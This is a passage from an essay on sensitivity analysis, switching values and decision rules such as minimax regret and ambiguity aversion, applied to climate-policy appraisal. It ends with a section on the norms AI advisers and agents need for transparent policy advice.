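When even that is too slow, analysts can train a fast approximation of the model on a limited number of runs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) describes how to do this with neural networks or with Gaussian processes, which also estimate their own error. An approximation that is accurate on average can still give the wrong verdict when two options are nearly equal, so it makes sense to rerun the original model in those cases.

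### Which option wins?

Sobol indices show how much each input contributes to a number's variance, but a decision maker needs to know whether the best option changes. If the measure in the example cost 0.5 instead of 1, it would pass in 51 percent of cases, and at 1.5 it would never pass. The Sobol indices are 47, 47 and 6 percent at all three costs, because subtracting a different constant doesn't affect the variance. The indices therefore don't show whether varying the inputs can change the recommendation.

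One remedy is to analyse the verdict, scoring it 1 if the measure passes and 0 if it fails. At a cost of 1, each input alone then explains only 21 percent of the variance. The interaction, which had looked minor, explains 57 percent, because the measure can't pass unless both a and b exceed 0.83.

Uncertainty that affects every option equally can also mislead. Suppose policy B is worth X, which could be anything from 0 to 100, and policy A is worth X + D, where D lies between −5 and 5. If X and D are independent and uniform, X explains 99 percent of the variance in the value of A. But which policy is better depends only on the sign of D, so measuring X more precisely would not help an analyst choose between them. The analysis should therefore examine the difference in value between A and B.

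A more direct approach is to look for switching values, the input values at which the recommendation changes. The US Office of Management and Budget told agencies in 2003, in guidance that Saltelli quotes, that sensitivity analysis can find these "switch points". It added that analysts usually change one assumption at a time but can also change several together.

The second approach is safer, because an input's switching value depends on the other inputs. If b is 0.6, the switching value of a is 1.67, which is outside a's range, so a appears unable to change the recommendation. If b is 1.2, the switching value is 0.83, well inside the range. The analyst therefore needs to find the combinations of a and b at which the recommendation changes, which here form the curve ab = 1.

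The two advisers' dispute about the £60 million measure also becomes clearer on such a map. The measure prevents £1,000 million of harm in a hundred years, so it passes if the discount rate is below about 2.81 percent. With pure time preference at 0.5 percent, the switching value for growth depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, η:

| η | Growth at which the recommendation changes |
|---|---|
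| 1 | 2.31% |
| 1.25 | 1.85% |
| 1.5 | 1.54% |
| 2 | 1.16% |

The reviewers of the Treasury's discount rate thought growth of 1 to 1.75 percent plausible. Within that range, growth can reverse the recommendation only if η is above about 1.32. The advisers set η at 1.5, so their recommendation depended on the growth rate they assumed. With the reviewers' recommended value of 1.25, the measure passes at every growth rate in that range.

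Nobody can draw such a map for dozens of inputs, but an analyst can collect the random runs in which the recommendation changes and look for what they have in common.

### A global analysis of DICE

Anderson and colleagues applied global sensitivity analysis to the 2007 version of DICE. They started with eight inputs that Nordhaus had selected and varied one at a time, in steps of one standard deviation, up to six.

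In his tests, the variables' order of importance depended on how far he moved them. The social cost of carbon for 2005 starts at $28 per ton of carbon. A change of one standard deviation in climate sensitivity raises it to $38, and the same change in productivity growth raises it to $36. At two standard deviations, productivity growth has the larger effect ($48 against $46), and at three, climate sensitivity does ($53 against $51).

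The tests also understated the influence of the initial cost of the backstop technology, a clean substitute that could replace all fossil fuels. Moving this input by five standard deviations left the social cost of carbon at $28.10. But when Anderson and colleagues varied all eight inputs together, the interaction between this input and productivity growth influenced the social cost of carbon more than any other interaction did. Presumably a clean substitute matters more when fast growth would otherwise produce high emissions. Interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for 42 percent of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61 percent of the variance in emissions in 2105.

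They then varied all 51 inputs, each by up to 10 percent either side of its standard value, and ranked them by how far learning each one would shift the whole distribution of results. Some of the rankings were:

| Input | Social cost of carbon, 2005 | Best carbon tax, 2015 | Emissions, 2105 | Temperature, 2105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly output depends on capital | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Exponent of the damage function | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
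| Climate sensitivity | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 4 | 4 | 11 | 19 |
| Coefficient of the damage function | 5 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| Initial productivity | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 9 | 10 | 15 | 29 |
| Productivity growth | 11 | 11 | 3 | 7 |

Anderson and colleagues found that none of Nordhaus's eight inputs was the most influential for any result they examined. The most influential input for the social cost of carbon was one that economists usually estimate from data and then take as given. Anderson and colleagues reasonably conclude that analysts should vary such inputs as well as the speculative ones.

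Pure time preference surprisingly ranks only ninth for the social cost of carbon, although changing it had raised Nordhaus's carbon price ninefold in his reply to Stern. It ranks low because each input varied by only 10 percent either way. DICE-2007 sets pure time preference at 1.5 percent, so the range tested was 1.35 to 1.65 percent, far from Stern's 0.1 percent. The ranking shows which inputs matter most if every standard value is wrong by a similar percentage, but people disagree about some inputs far more than others, so it doesn't show which disagreements matter most. Anderson and colleagues got consistent results with ranges of 5 and 20 percent, but those also vary every input by the same percentage.

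They also found that η has by far the largest effect on total utility, the quantity that DICE maximises, and they take this as support for the importance of discounting. This support is weak because changing η changes the scale on which the model measures utility. With the formula c^(1−η)/(1−η), the same consumption of 10 has a utility of −0.20 when η is 1.8 and −0.05 when η is 2.2. The finding that η ranks fourth by its effect on the carbon tax is better evidence, since a government can choose a tax.

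An analyst who can't justify a single set of probability distributions for a model's inputs can try several. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) did this for DICE and found that climate sensitivity was the most important input under every set, as measured by first-order indices. This is stronger evidence of its importance than ranking first under one arbitrary set.

### Choices that aren't numbers

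Structural assumptions are harder to vary because there may be no range to draw from. For example, a model might assume that warming lowers output once or that it slows growth, and no number lies halfway between the two. Multiverse analysis, which Gao and Xiao's agents applied to published papers, can still vary such assumptions by running every defensible combination of them and reporting all the results. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) compares this approach to taking every path, instead of just one, in Borges's story about a garden of forking paths.

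The £60 million measure provides a small example. Keep pure time preference at 0.5 percent and η at 1.5. The £1,000 million of harm might be a fixed sum, such as the damage to a town that will never grow. Or it might be an estimate for the town as it is today, in which case the harm will increase as the town grows with the economy. With three growth forecasts, this gives six present values, in millions of pounds:

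| Growth | Harm stays the same | Harm grows with the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 135 | 368 |
| 1.5% | 64 | 287 |
| 2% | 30 | 223 |

The measure passes in five cases out of six. A specification curve plots such results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. Here the results are 30, 64, 135, 223, 287 and 368, and the three lowest all come from treating the harm as fixed. The curve shows that this choice matters more than the growth forecast, and that the forecast can reverse the recommendation only if the harm is treated as fixed.

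The share of cases in which the measure passes depends on which options the analyst lists, so five out of six is not a probability. If she also tried growth of 1.75 percent, the present values would be 44 and 253, and the measure would pass in six cases out of eight. The share would fall even though she had learned nothing new about the world. The pattern of passes and failures is more informative than the share.

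Analysts can combine this method with a global analysis by making each structural choice an input that switches between forms. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) similarly recommend varying the scenario along with everything else in one analysis, instead of running a separate analysis for each scenario. A combined analysis also captures interactions between structural choices and numerical inputs, such as the one between growth and the form of the harm. The number of combinations grows quickly, although AI agents have made it much easier to run them.

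### Where the numbers came from

All these methods start from a finished model. Saltelli and colleagues therefore proposed sensitivity auditing, which extends the examination to how people built the model and what they are using it for. (The "Latinorum" of their title comes from a novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a parishioner.) The auditor follows seven rules:

1. Check whether anyone is using mathematics to impress or confuse.
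2. Hunt for assumptions, including unstated ones.
3. Check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty.
4. Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Make the model open to inspection.
6. Ask whether the model answers the right question.
7. Carry out a proper global sensitivity analysis.

A Dutch study of overhead power lines shows what the second rule can uncover. The Netherlands' public health institute calculated that the lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, in a country with about 110 cases. Later researchers identified 35 assumptions behind this figure, some of them missing from the report. They asked experts, including some from the institute, to rank the assumptions by their likely influence, and then graded the support for each one. The assumptions ranked most influential had the weakest support. The top-ranked assumption was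 that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had told the institute to assume.

The experts also found that the most problematic assumptions were in the inputs to the institute's calculation, which it had taken from other disciplines. An analyst could have varied every step of that calculation without questioning those assumptions.

The grading comes from an older scheme called NUSAP, which gives each quantity a numeral, a unit, a spread, an assessment of reliability, and a pedigree. The pedigree describes how people produced the number, and a typical scale for its evidence runs from crude speculation to direct measurement with a large sample. The damage estimate in DICE-2023, for example, combines evidence and judgment, and a global sensitivity analysis could vary the total without showing that some parts are much better supported than others. The assumptions that most need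 checking are those with a weak pedigree and a strong influence on the result.

Precision can be a warning sign too. According to *When All Models Are Wrong*, the *Stern Review* estimated that climate change could cause an additional 165,000 to 250,000 child deaths a year by 2100 in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. That range extends about 20 percent either side of its midpoint, even though the number of deaths depends on a century of medicine, politics and economic growth. The article argues that no set of models can be that precise.

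Asking whether the model addresses the right question takes more judgment than any other part of an audit. Lo Piano and colleagues apply the rules to PISA, the international test that ranks countries by the problem-solving skills of their 15-year-olds. They object that the test treats education mainly as a means to economic growth and ignores differences between national curricula that may themselves be valuable. Better estimates of the uncertainty in a country's rank wouldn't address this objection.

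Auditing depends on judgment, so people can abuse it. When the US budget office proposed new standards for risk assessment in 2006, critics accused it of trying to slow down regulation in the name of transparency. Any large model has doubtful assumptions, and an opponent can always list more of them. A list becomes a serious objection when the auditor shows that a defensible change to one assumption, or to several together, would alter the recommendation.

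### Ranges, correlations and missing options

Every range is an assumption too. In the ab − 1 example, an analyst who wanted the measure to fail could remove every reversal by lowering the top of both ranges from 1.2 to 1, without changing the model or the best guesses. Saltelli cites the economist Edward Leamer's test, under which a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the range of results is narrow enough to be useful. Many conclusions will fail this test, and Leamer suspected that analysts avoid such methods because their honesty "seems destructive".

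A range can also be wrong by accident. To assess Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a store for nuclear waste, modellers used a system of 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeps down through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the planned store's depth, which suggested that water could travel about 3,000 millimetres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but water can flow much faster through cracks. No sensitivity analysis confined to the original range could have revealed this error.

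A rule for setting ranges can fail in the same way. In the ranking of 51 inputs, the coefficient of the linear term in the damage function tied for last on every result. Its standard value in DICE-2007 is zero, so a range based on 10 percent of that value left it fixed at zero. Its rank therefore doesn't show whether a linear term belongs in the function.

Correlations between inputs can change the chance of a reversal and make the inputs harder to rank. If a and b always take the same value, the measure passes whenever that value exceeds 1, which happens in 22 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent when a and b are independent. If b is low whenever a is high, so that they always add up to 1.5, the measure never passes. Each input has the same range and distribution in all three situations. When two inputs move together, you can't tell from the data how much of the variance belongs to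 each, so the usual Sobol formulas no longer divide it cleanly. Anderson and colleagues used their alternative ranking partly because it still measures how strongly a result depends on an input when inputs are correlated.

Finally, no method varies an assumption that nobody thought of, such as the many choices missing from the checklist for AI analysts. People who know the problem but didn't build the model can sometimes fill such gaps. *When All Models Are Wrong* describes a British project in which experts and laypeople studied recurrent flooding together. They discarded the standard hydrological models, built a new one, and found ways of reducing the risk that nobody had considered. A sensitivity analysis of the standard models could at best have shown which of the existing options was most robust.

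## How should a system choose when defensible models disagree?

A sensitivity analysis can show that a recommendation depends on an assumption that no available evidence settles. The government still has to decide how fast to cut emissions, and delaying is also a choice. It faces deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know or agree on the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and these can lead to different choices even when the models and values stay the same.

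### Four rules

Suppose a government can act fast or slowly, and two defensible models disagree about climate damage. The total costs, abatement and damage together, are:

| | Damage is mild | Damage is severe |
|---|---|---|
| Act fast | 4 | 6 |
| Act slowly | 2 | 20 |

One rule is to maximise expected value across the models. The government gives each model a probability and picks the option with the best probability-weighted average result. If p is the probability of severe damage, acting fast costs 4 + 2p on average and acting slowly costs 2 + 18p, so acting fast is better when p exceeds 12.5 percent. This rule takes account of how likely each model is, but someone has to supply the probabilities, and there may be no good basis for them.

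Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it needs no probabilities. Here it picks acting fast, which has a worst-case loss of 6, compared with 20 for acting slowly. Its appeal is that it guarantees the loss will be no greater than 6. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that the statistician Leonard Savage criticised maximin in 1951 as too pessimistic. For example, if the loss from acting slowly in the severe case were only 6.1, maximin would still choose to act fast, giving up a possible saving of 2 to avoid a possible extra loss of 0.1.

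Savage suggested what is now called minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best available option, is smallest. Acting fast costs 2 more than acting slowly if damage is mild, and acting slowly costs 14 more than acting fast if damage is severe. The rule therefore favours acting fast. If acting slowly under severe damage cost 6.1 instead of 20, its largest regret would be 0.1, and the rule would favour acting slowly.

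The main argument for minimax regret is that it limits how wrong a choice can turn out to be. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, adds that when a choice between two options rests on sample data, regret equals the probability of choosing wrongly times the loss from doing so. The rule therefore accounts for how much harm each mistake would do, as the argument from inductive risk requires. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), theorists of policy choice mostly study this rule, although regret is hard to interpret in concrete terms.

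Regret also depends on which options are being compared. Suppose plan A leads to a loss of 3 in one state of the world and 6 in another, while plan B leads to losses of 6 and 4. The largest regrets are 2 for A and 3 for B, so the rule picks A. If we add plan C, with losses of 10 and 0, the largest regrets become 6 for A, 4 for B and 7 for C, so the rule picks B. Adding C reverses the choice between A and B, even though the rule doesn't pick C.

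The fourth rule, smooth ambiguity aversion, comes from a 2005 paper by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. It lies between expected value and maximin. The government still weights the models, but before averaging, it transforms each model's expected result so that bad results count disproportionately:

value of an option = sum over models of (weight × φ(expected utility in that model))

Here φ is an increasing function that flattens as results improve. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected value. *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) justifies a curved φ on the grounds that the weights are partly subjective and plain averaging does not reflect any reluctance to rely on them.

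In the example, a simple version squares each cost before averaging. Acting fast is then better when the probability of severe damage exceeds 3.2 percent, instead of 12.5 percent. With fourth powers, the threshold is 0.15 percent. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) points out that the rule becomes maximin in the limit. The difficulty is that someone has to decide how curved to make φ, and no observation of the climate can help with that.

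### A third state

In the two-state example, all the rules favour acting fast unless severe damage is quite unlikely. Now suppose an economist points out that cutting emissions quickly might turn out to be very expensive:

| | Mild damage | Severe damage | Cutting emissions is very expensive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act fast | 4 | 6 | 30 | 27 |
| Act slowly | 2 | 20 | 3 | 14 |

Minimax regret now favours acting slowly, and so does maximin, because the worst cost of acting slowly is 20, compared with 30 for the alternative. Neither rule depends on how likely the new state is. A government that uses minimax regret doesn't have to choose probabilities, but its decision then depends on which states it chooses to list.

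The other two rules do respond to the new state's probability. Under them, acting fast is better when the chance of severe damage exceeds these values:

| Chance that cutting emissions is very expensive | Averaging costs | Averaging squared costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| 20% | 43.8% | 49.9% |

If the new state has a probability of 1 percent, it barely affects the expected-value rule but reverses the choice under minimax regret. The last row shows that the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on whether the worst possibilities come from climate change or from the cost of cutting emissions. Ambiguity aversion usually seems to favour cuts, and *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) cites work by Millner, Dietz and Heal in which the value of cuts rises with it. When very expensive cuts are likely enough, however,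 greater ambiguity aversion favours acting slowly.

Giving every model equal weight doesn't stop the choice from depending on which models are listed, either. With three equally weighted models, acting fast costs 13.3 on average and acting slowly costs 8.3. If three research teams each publish a version of the severe model with the same costs, the list grows to five models. Acting fast then costs 10.4 on average and acting slowly costs 13, so acting fast becomes the better choice. Duplicates at least don't affect minimax regret.

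A government that can choose an intermediate speed needn't reverse itself so sharply. Manski shows that under minimax regret, a planner who can divide a population between two treatments should use both as a hedge. If costs here varied in proportion to the mix, adding a third state would still cut the share of effort the rule assigns to the fast policy from 87.5 percent to 34 percent.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose a remedy. Instead of treating each state as either possible or impossible, the planner gives it a degree of membership between 0 and 1 and multiplies the regret in that state by this number. In the example, if the first two states have full membership, the third reverses the choice only if its membership exceeds 14/27, or about 0.52. Degrees of membership needn't add up to 1, so adding a state doesn't force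 the planner to lower the others. (The same trick fails for maximin. If every outcome has positive welfare, a state with zero membership gets a weighted welfare of zero, so an impossible state becomes the worst case.)

Their method can also include a residual state, "none of the above", for which the planner gives only bounds on how much better or worse one option might be. They use this state to express the precautionary principle. If nasty surprises are more likely under slow cuts, a large enough possible loss in the residual state favours fast cuts. In the three-state example, with a membership of 0.1, that loss would have to exceed 270 to reverse the choice again.

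This is more flexible than a fixed list, but it again requires somebody to choose a number. The meaning of a membership of 0.52 is also less clear than that of a probability of 12.5 percent, and Dominitz and Manski themselves consider it an open question whether decision makers will find the idea useful. It is not obvious which option is the safe one either, since very rapid changes to an energy system could also bring harmful surprises.

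### A hundred climate models

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Lisa Rennels and her co-authors apply minimax regret to integrated assessment models. They combine five socioeconomic scenarios, two climate models, two versions of abatement costs and five damage functions into 100 model structures. (The paper mentions six damage functions in one place but lists only five.) For each structure, they find the policy with the highest expected welfare. They then calculate each policy's regret in all 100 structures and pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

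That policy reaches net zero in 2050. It limits peak warming to between 1.8 and 2.6°C, depending on the structure, whereas peak warming across all the policies can reach 5°C. A policy that maximises average welfare, treating every structure as equally likely, reaches net zero nearly thirty years later.

The regret-minimising policy is strict because emitting too much causes far more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the best amount by 500 billion tons of carbon leads to about four times as much regret, on average, as falling short by the same amount, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. The damage and socioeconomic modules drive this asymmetry. Regret is highest when a government cuts emissions slowly and warming then persistently slows economic growth. Planning for a future with low emissions and then getting one with high emissions also causes high regret.

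The assumption that climate damage has lasting effects on growth, which raised the carbon price in Dietz and Stern's experiments, is influential here too, although the evidence for it remains ambiguous. Minimax regret counts a model with this assumption in full, however doubtful the model is.

Neither structure for abatement costs is comparably bad. Both come from DICE-2016 and differ only in whether net negative emissions become possible after 2050 or after 2100. Rennels and colleagues do vary the cost of clean technology within each structure, but they average over those variations before calculating regret. A world in which emissions cuts are very expensive therefore can't produce the largest regret here, though it does in the three-state table. The researchers say few cost functions were available in a usable form. This is a reasonable excuse, but it means the availability of published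 equations helped determine the recommended date for net zero.

The thirty-year gap is also weaker evidence about the choice of rule than it seems. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the policy with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches net zero in 2050. A policy's regret in a structure is the best achievable welfare there minus the policy's own welfare. Because the best achievable welfare in each structure is the same for every policy, the candidate with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare. The equal-weights planner would have chosen that policy, and reached net zero in 2050, if it had been limited to the same 100 candidates. It reached net zero later when it was free to design its own path. Much of the gap may therefore come from the different sets of options, not from aversion to regret.

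The asymmetry doesn't depend on this comparison, and it also held when the discount rate was raised. The main runs set pure time preference at 0.5 percent and the elasticity of marginal utility at 1. Raising them to 1 percent and 1.5 increases the discount rate substantially, from 2.5 to 4 percent if growth is 2 percent. This generally made the policies less strict, but the regret-minimising policy still cut emissions rapidly. Rennels and colleagues expect that a high enough rate would weaken the asymmetry by shrinking the largest future losses.

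### Manski's case against certainty

Manski has argued for decades that policy analysts express far more certainty than they have, which he calls "incredible certitude". He thinks researchers make exact predictions from assumptions they can't defend because other scientists reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers. In one form, "dueling certitudes", two camps make contradictory predictions from different assumptions and neither admits that the other might be right. Manski thinks analysts should keep every credible model and let the planner choose a policy using a rule such as minimax regret, though the planner can then call that policy only reasonable, not optimal.

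He particularly objects to averaging the forecasts of climate models. Averages often look more accurate than the models behind them, but part of this advantage follows from algebra alone. Suppose two models forecast 2 and 4°C of warming and the truth is 6°C. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. The average forecast is 3°C, and its squared error is 9. That is lower than the models' mean squared error, even though both models were badly wrong, but still higher than the better model's error of 4. The weights are also arbitrary, since many studies count each participating model once.

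In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, Manski (2026) applies this criticism to two American reports from 2025. In July, the Department of Energy published a report by five scientists known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change. A September report by sixteen researchers for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare had become even stronger since 2009.

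Manski sees these as dueling certitudes. The Academies' report describes the harm from warming qualitatively, doesn't discuss the cost of cutting emissions, and cites no research by the other side. The Department's report gives more attention to uncertainty and costs, but portrays mainstream research throughout as biased towards aggressive policies. He suspects both institutions of mixing science with advocacy when they chose their authors.

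The Department's report gives something close to switching values. It says strict controls become more urgent if climate sensitivity is above 4.5°C, and no controls are worth their cost if it is below 2°C. The Intergovernmental Panel's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C falls between these values, and the report accepts that some action is justified there, mostly later this century. Yet the report argues against regulating vehicle emissions, partly on the grounds that American cuts would have no measurable effect on the climate. Manski replies that this could equally be a reason for worldwide action. A measurable effect is also a poor test of value, since the benefit of cuts can be too small to detect in global temperatures and still exceed their cost.

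Manski's criticism of the Academies seems partly unfair. The committee's task was to say whether emissions endanger health and welfare, which doesn't depend on the cost of cutting them. Treating both sides equally is also risky under his preferred rule. If every position with a published report becomes a state of the world, a group can change the policy just by getting a sufficiently alarming state onto the list. Manski requires the states to be credible, but he acknowledges that credibility is hard to define.

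In earlier work, he and two co-authors treated the discount rate as uncertain and minimised regret over a range of rates. This makes sense when people disagree about growth. When they disagree about pure time preference, there may be no true rate to discover, and regrets calculated at different rates aren't obviously comparable. A loss in 2150 has a much larger present value at a low rate, so scenarios with low rates can dominate the result even if no one has argued that those rates are right.

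### The Bayesian defence

A Bayesian planner would answer that Manski's point about forecasts doesn't apply to the expected-value rule. She works out how each policy would do in each model and averages those results, rather than merging the models into one forecast. The difference matters when damage rises more than proportionally with warming. If damage equals the square of warming, forecasts of 2 and 4°C imply damage of 4 and 16, or 10 on average, while a merged forecast of 3°C implies only 9. Manski's complaint about the weights still applies to her.

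Sims's *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* gives the main argument for using weights anyway. Minimax rules can violate the sure-thing principle, the principle that two options should be compared only by the outcomes in which they differ. A planner who violates it can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims sees minimax calculations as useful shortcuts because they can suggest beliefs the planner hadn't considered, but he thinks she should then ask whether she actually holds those beliefs.

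This is good advice for the three-state table. Suppose the planner, when pressed, puts severe damage at 30 percent and very expensive cuts at 1 percent. Acting fast then costs about 4.9 on average and acting slowly about 7.4. If she follows minimax regret and acts slowly, she is choosing as if she believed different probabilities from the ones she gave.

Sims also complained in 2001 that studies of robust monetary policy examined minor uncertainties carefully while holding the major ones fixed. For example, they ignored that interest rates can't fall far below zero, which became a serious problem for central banks after 2008. Rennels and colleagues make a milder version of the same mistake by treating abatement costs thinly. Bayesians can make this mistake as easily as users of minimax, by leaving out a possible state of the world.

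Weights also let new evidence change a decision in a sensible way. The Intergovernmental Panel narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity between its fifth and sixth reports. Freeman, Groom and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action*, find that Bayesian updating on this evidence may strengthen the case for action for a policymaker whom the earlier report left unconvinced, even though the narrower range, taken at face value, weakens that case by making extreme warming less likely. For example, suppose she expects a sensitivity of 2°C, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and the evidence points to 3°C. Her estimate rises to 2.4°C if the evidence has a standard deviation of 1, and to 2.7°C if it has a standard deviation of 0.5, because she gives more precise evidence more weight.

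However, when the data can't distinguish the models, the choice depends on their initial weights. One proposal in AI theory is to base these weights on simplicity. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of machine intelligence, for example, scores an agent by its average performance over all possible environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Dominitz and Manski discuss this definition and know of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Favouring simplicity could be harmful in climate economics, where a damage function with an extra term for extreme warming is more complicated than one without it, but today's data barely distinguish the two. A system that favoured simplicity would therefore lean towards low damage estimates for reasons unrelated to the climate.

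Defenders of ambiguity aversion also reject the sure-thing principle as a test of rationality. Their standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn (a version appears in Hill 2020), which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, because they know the chance of red. For the same reason, they would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, but neither preference seems foolish.

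But such a person may turn down information. Suppose she has bet on "green or blue" and someone offers to tell her whether the ball is blue. If it is, she wins, as she would have with "red or blue". If it isn't, she is left with a bet on green and would rather have one on red. She may refuse to hear the answer because it could make her regret a bet she now prefers. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, regard this aversion to information as absurd. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that it reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity, and Hill argues that the apparent conflict comes from misstating what consistency over time requires.

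Their replies may successfully defend ambiguity aversion as a theory of rational choice, but a system that advises on climate policy for decades still needs a safeguard against ignoring free evidence. One option is to compare whole plans, each specifying what to do after every possible finding, and then stick to the chosen plan. Another is to use expected value and report the probabilities at which the recommendation changes, so that people with different beliefs can see which recommendation follows from theirs. The second seems better for most decisions, because people can debate a claim like "act fast if severe damage is more than 12.5 percent likely". Minimax regret is then a useful check on which mistakes would be worst.

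### Choices that can change later

The policies that Rennels and colleagues compare are fixed at the start and run to 2300, whatever anyone learns in the meantime. Real governments can revise their plans. Suppose a third option is to start cutting at a moderate pace and adjust after ten years, when it is clearer which state the world is in:

| | Mild damage | Severe damage | Cutting emissions is very expensive | Largest regret |
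|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act fast | 4 | 6 | 30 | 27 |
| Act slowly | 2 | 20 | 3 | 14 |
| Start, then adjust | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The adjustable policy is not the cheapest in any single scenario, but it is always close to the cheapest. Minimax regret and maximin both select it. If the probability of very expensive cuts is 10 percent, it also has the lowest expected cost whenever the probability of severe damage is between 10 and 82.5 percent. The government can therefore act without first settling the dispute about probabilities.

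This depends on learning the truth in time. If severe damage becomes apparent so late that the adjustable policy costs 18 in that state instead of 9, its largest regret is 12, and it is still the minimax-regret choice. But with the same 10 percent chance of very expensive cuts, no probability of severe damage now gives it the lowest expected cost, so the assumed speed of learning can decide whether a system that minimizes expected cost would ever choose it.

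Governments will probably learn what clean technology costs before they learn how bad extreme warming is, because they can build some of the technology now but may have to experience the warming to know its effects. The two damage functions compared earlier, one close to standard DICE and one in which output halves at 6°C, differ by only about 0.6 percent of output even at 3°C. By the time researchers could tell from the data which was right, much of the warming would have happened, and nobody could quickly undo it. That is a reason to start cutting emissions early and slow down if the costs prove too high, instead of waiting for proof of severe damage.

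Some measures are also easier for a government to change than others. It can lower a carbon tax within a year, but a power station or a railway lasts for decades. Research is another way to keep options open, and *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* mentions a method for finding clean-energy research investments that are robust to deep uncertainty. But a government may not adjust a policy even when it can. The British Treasury could have changed its main discount rate in any year, but took about 25 years to make a significant cut.

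## What norms should AI advisers and agents follow?

Suppose an official asks an AI system about the £60 million measure that would prevent £1,000 million of climate damage in a hundred years, and receives this answer:

> The measure is poor value for money. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, the damage it prevents is worth £30 million today, half the measure's cost. The government should not fund it.

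The arithmetic is right and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but the official can't tell what would reverse the advice, because different assumptions can produce the same 3.5 percent rate. Under the assumptions of the second adviser, who opposed the measure, it passes if growth falls from 2 percent to below 1.54 percent. The Treasury's old formula gives the same rate with a lower η and an allowance for catastrophic risk, but under that formula the measure passes only if growth falls below 1.31 percent.

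The system's role determines what the answer should have contained. An adviser leaves the decision to someone else, so its main duty is to give that person enough information to disagree with it. An agent that can spend the £60 million itself has no reader who might question the forecast, so it also needs a rule for when to stop and ask. The organisation that builds or deploys the system has duties too, because it controls the instructions, the default data, and whether anyone keeps a record of discarded analyses.

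### Rules for official analysis

British officials already have to do much of this. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, requires at least a sensitivity analysis and switching values for a preferred option, presented with the main results. Officials who give extra weight to benefits for poorer households must also show the unweighted figures, so that ministers can see what difference the weights make. For proposals that run to 2040 or beyond, officials should consider at least two climate scenarios, with 2°C and 4°C of warming.

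A companion guide on quality assurance, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), describes a log that records each assumption, its effect and reliability, who made it and why, and who approved it. The guide also separates verification, which tests whether an analysis meets its specification, from validation, which tests whether it is fit for its purpose. The sample answer would pass verification but fail validation.

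Good rules don't guarantee consistent assumptions. The Treasury sets the elasticity of marginal utility at 1.3 when it weights benefits by household income, but its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting sets it at 1. With growth of 2 percent, using 1.3 for both would have raised the old discount rate from 3.5 to 4.1 percent. There may be a good reason to treat inequality between households differently from inequality between generations. But a reader, or an AI that takes its inputs from these documents, has to compare the two to notice the difference.

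American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The Office of Management and Budget sets out the method in Circular A-4. It issued a new version in November 2023, but in January 2025 the White House ordered it to revoke that version and restore the 2003 one. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the 2023 version used a 2 percent discount rate, while the 2003 version uses rates of 3 and 7 percent.

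At a discount rate of 2 percent, a benefit of 1,000 in a hundred years is worth about 135 today. At 3 percent it is worth 50, and at 7 percent less than 1. An AI that applied the official rates would have approved a measure that cost 60 and produced this benefit in 2024, but rejected it in 2025, without any new evidence about the climate. Telling an AI to follow official guidance is therefore not neutral, although it does at least let readers see where the number came from.

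The 2003 circular also gives less guidance on deep uncertainty than on risks with known probabilities. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls its guidance vague for cases where analysts can't quantify the probability of harm, which is a particular problem for climate tipping points.

The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requires federal employees to document how uncertainty passes through their models. When they communicate a model's results, they should mention any "material assumptions". This comes close to naming the assumptions that decide the conclusion, but the order doesn't require them to give the values at which the conclusion would change.

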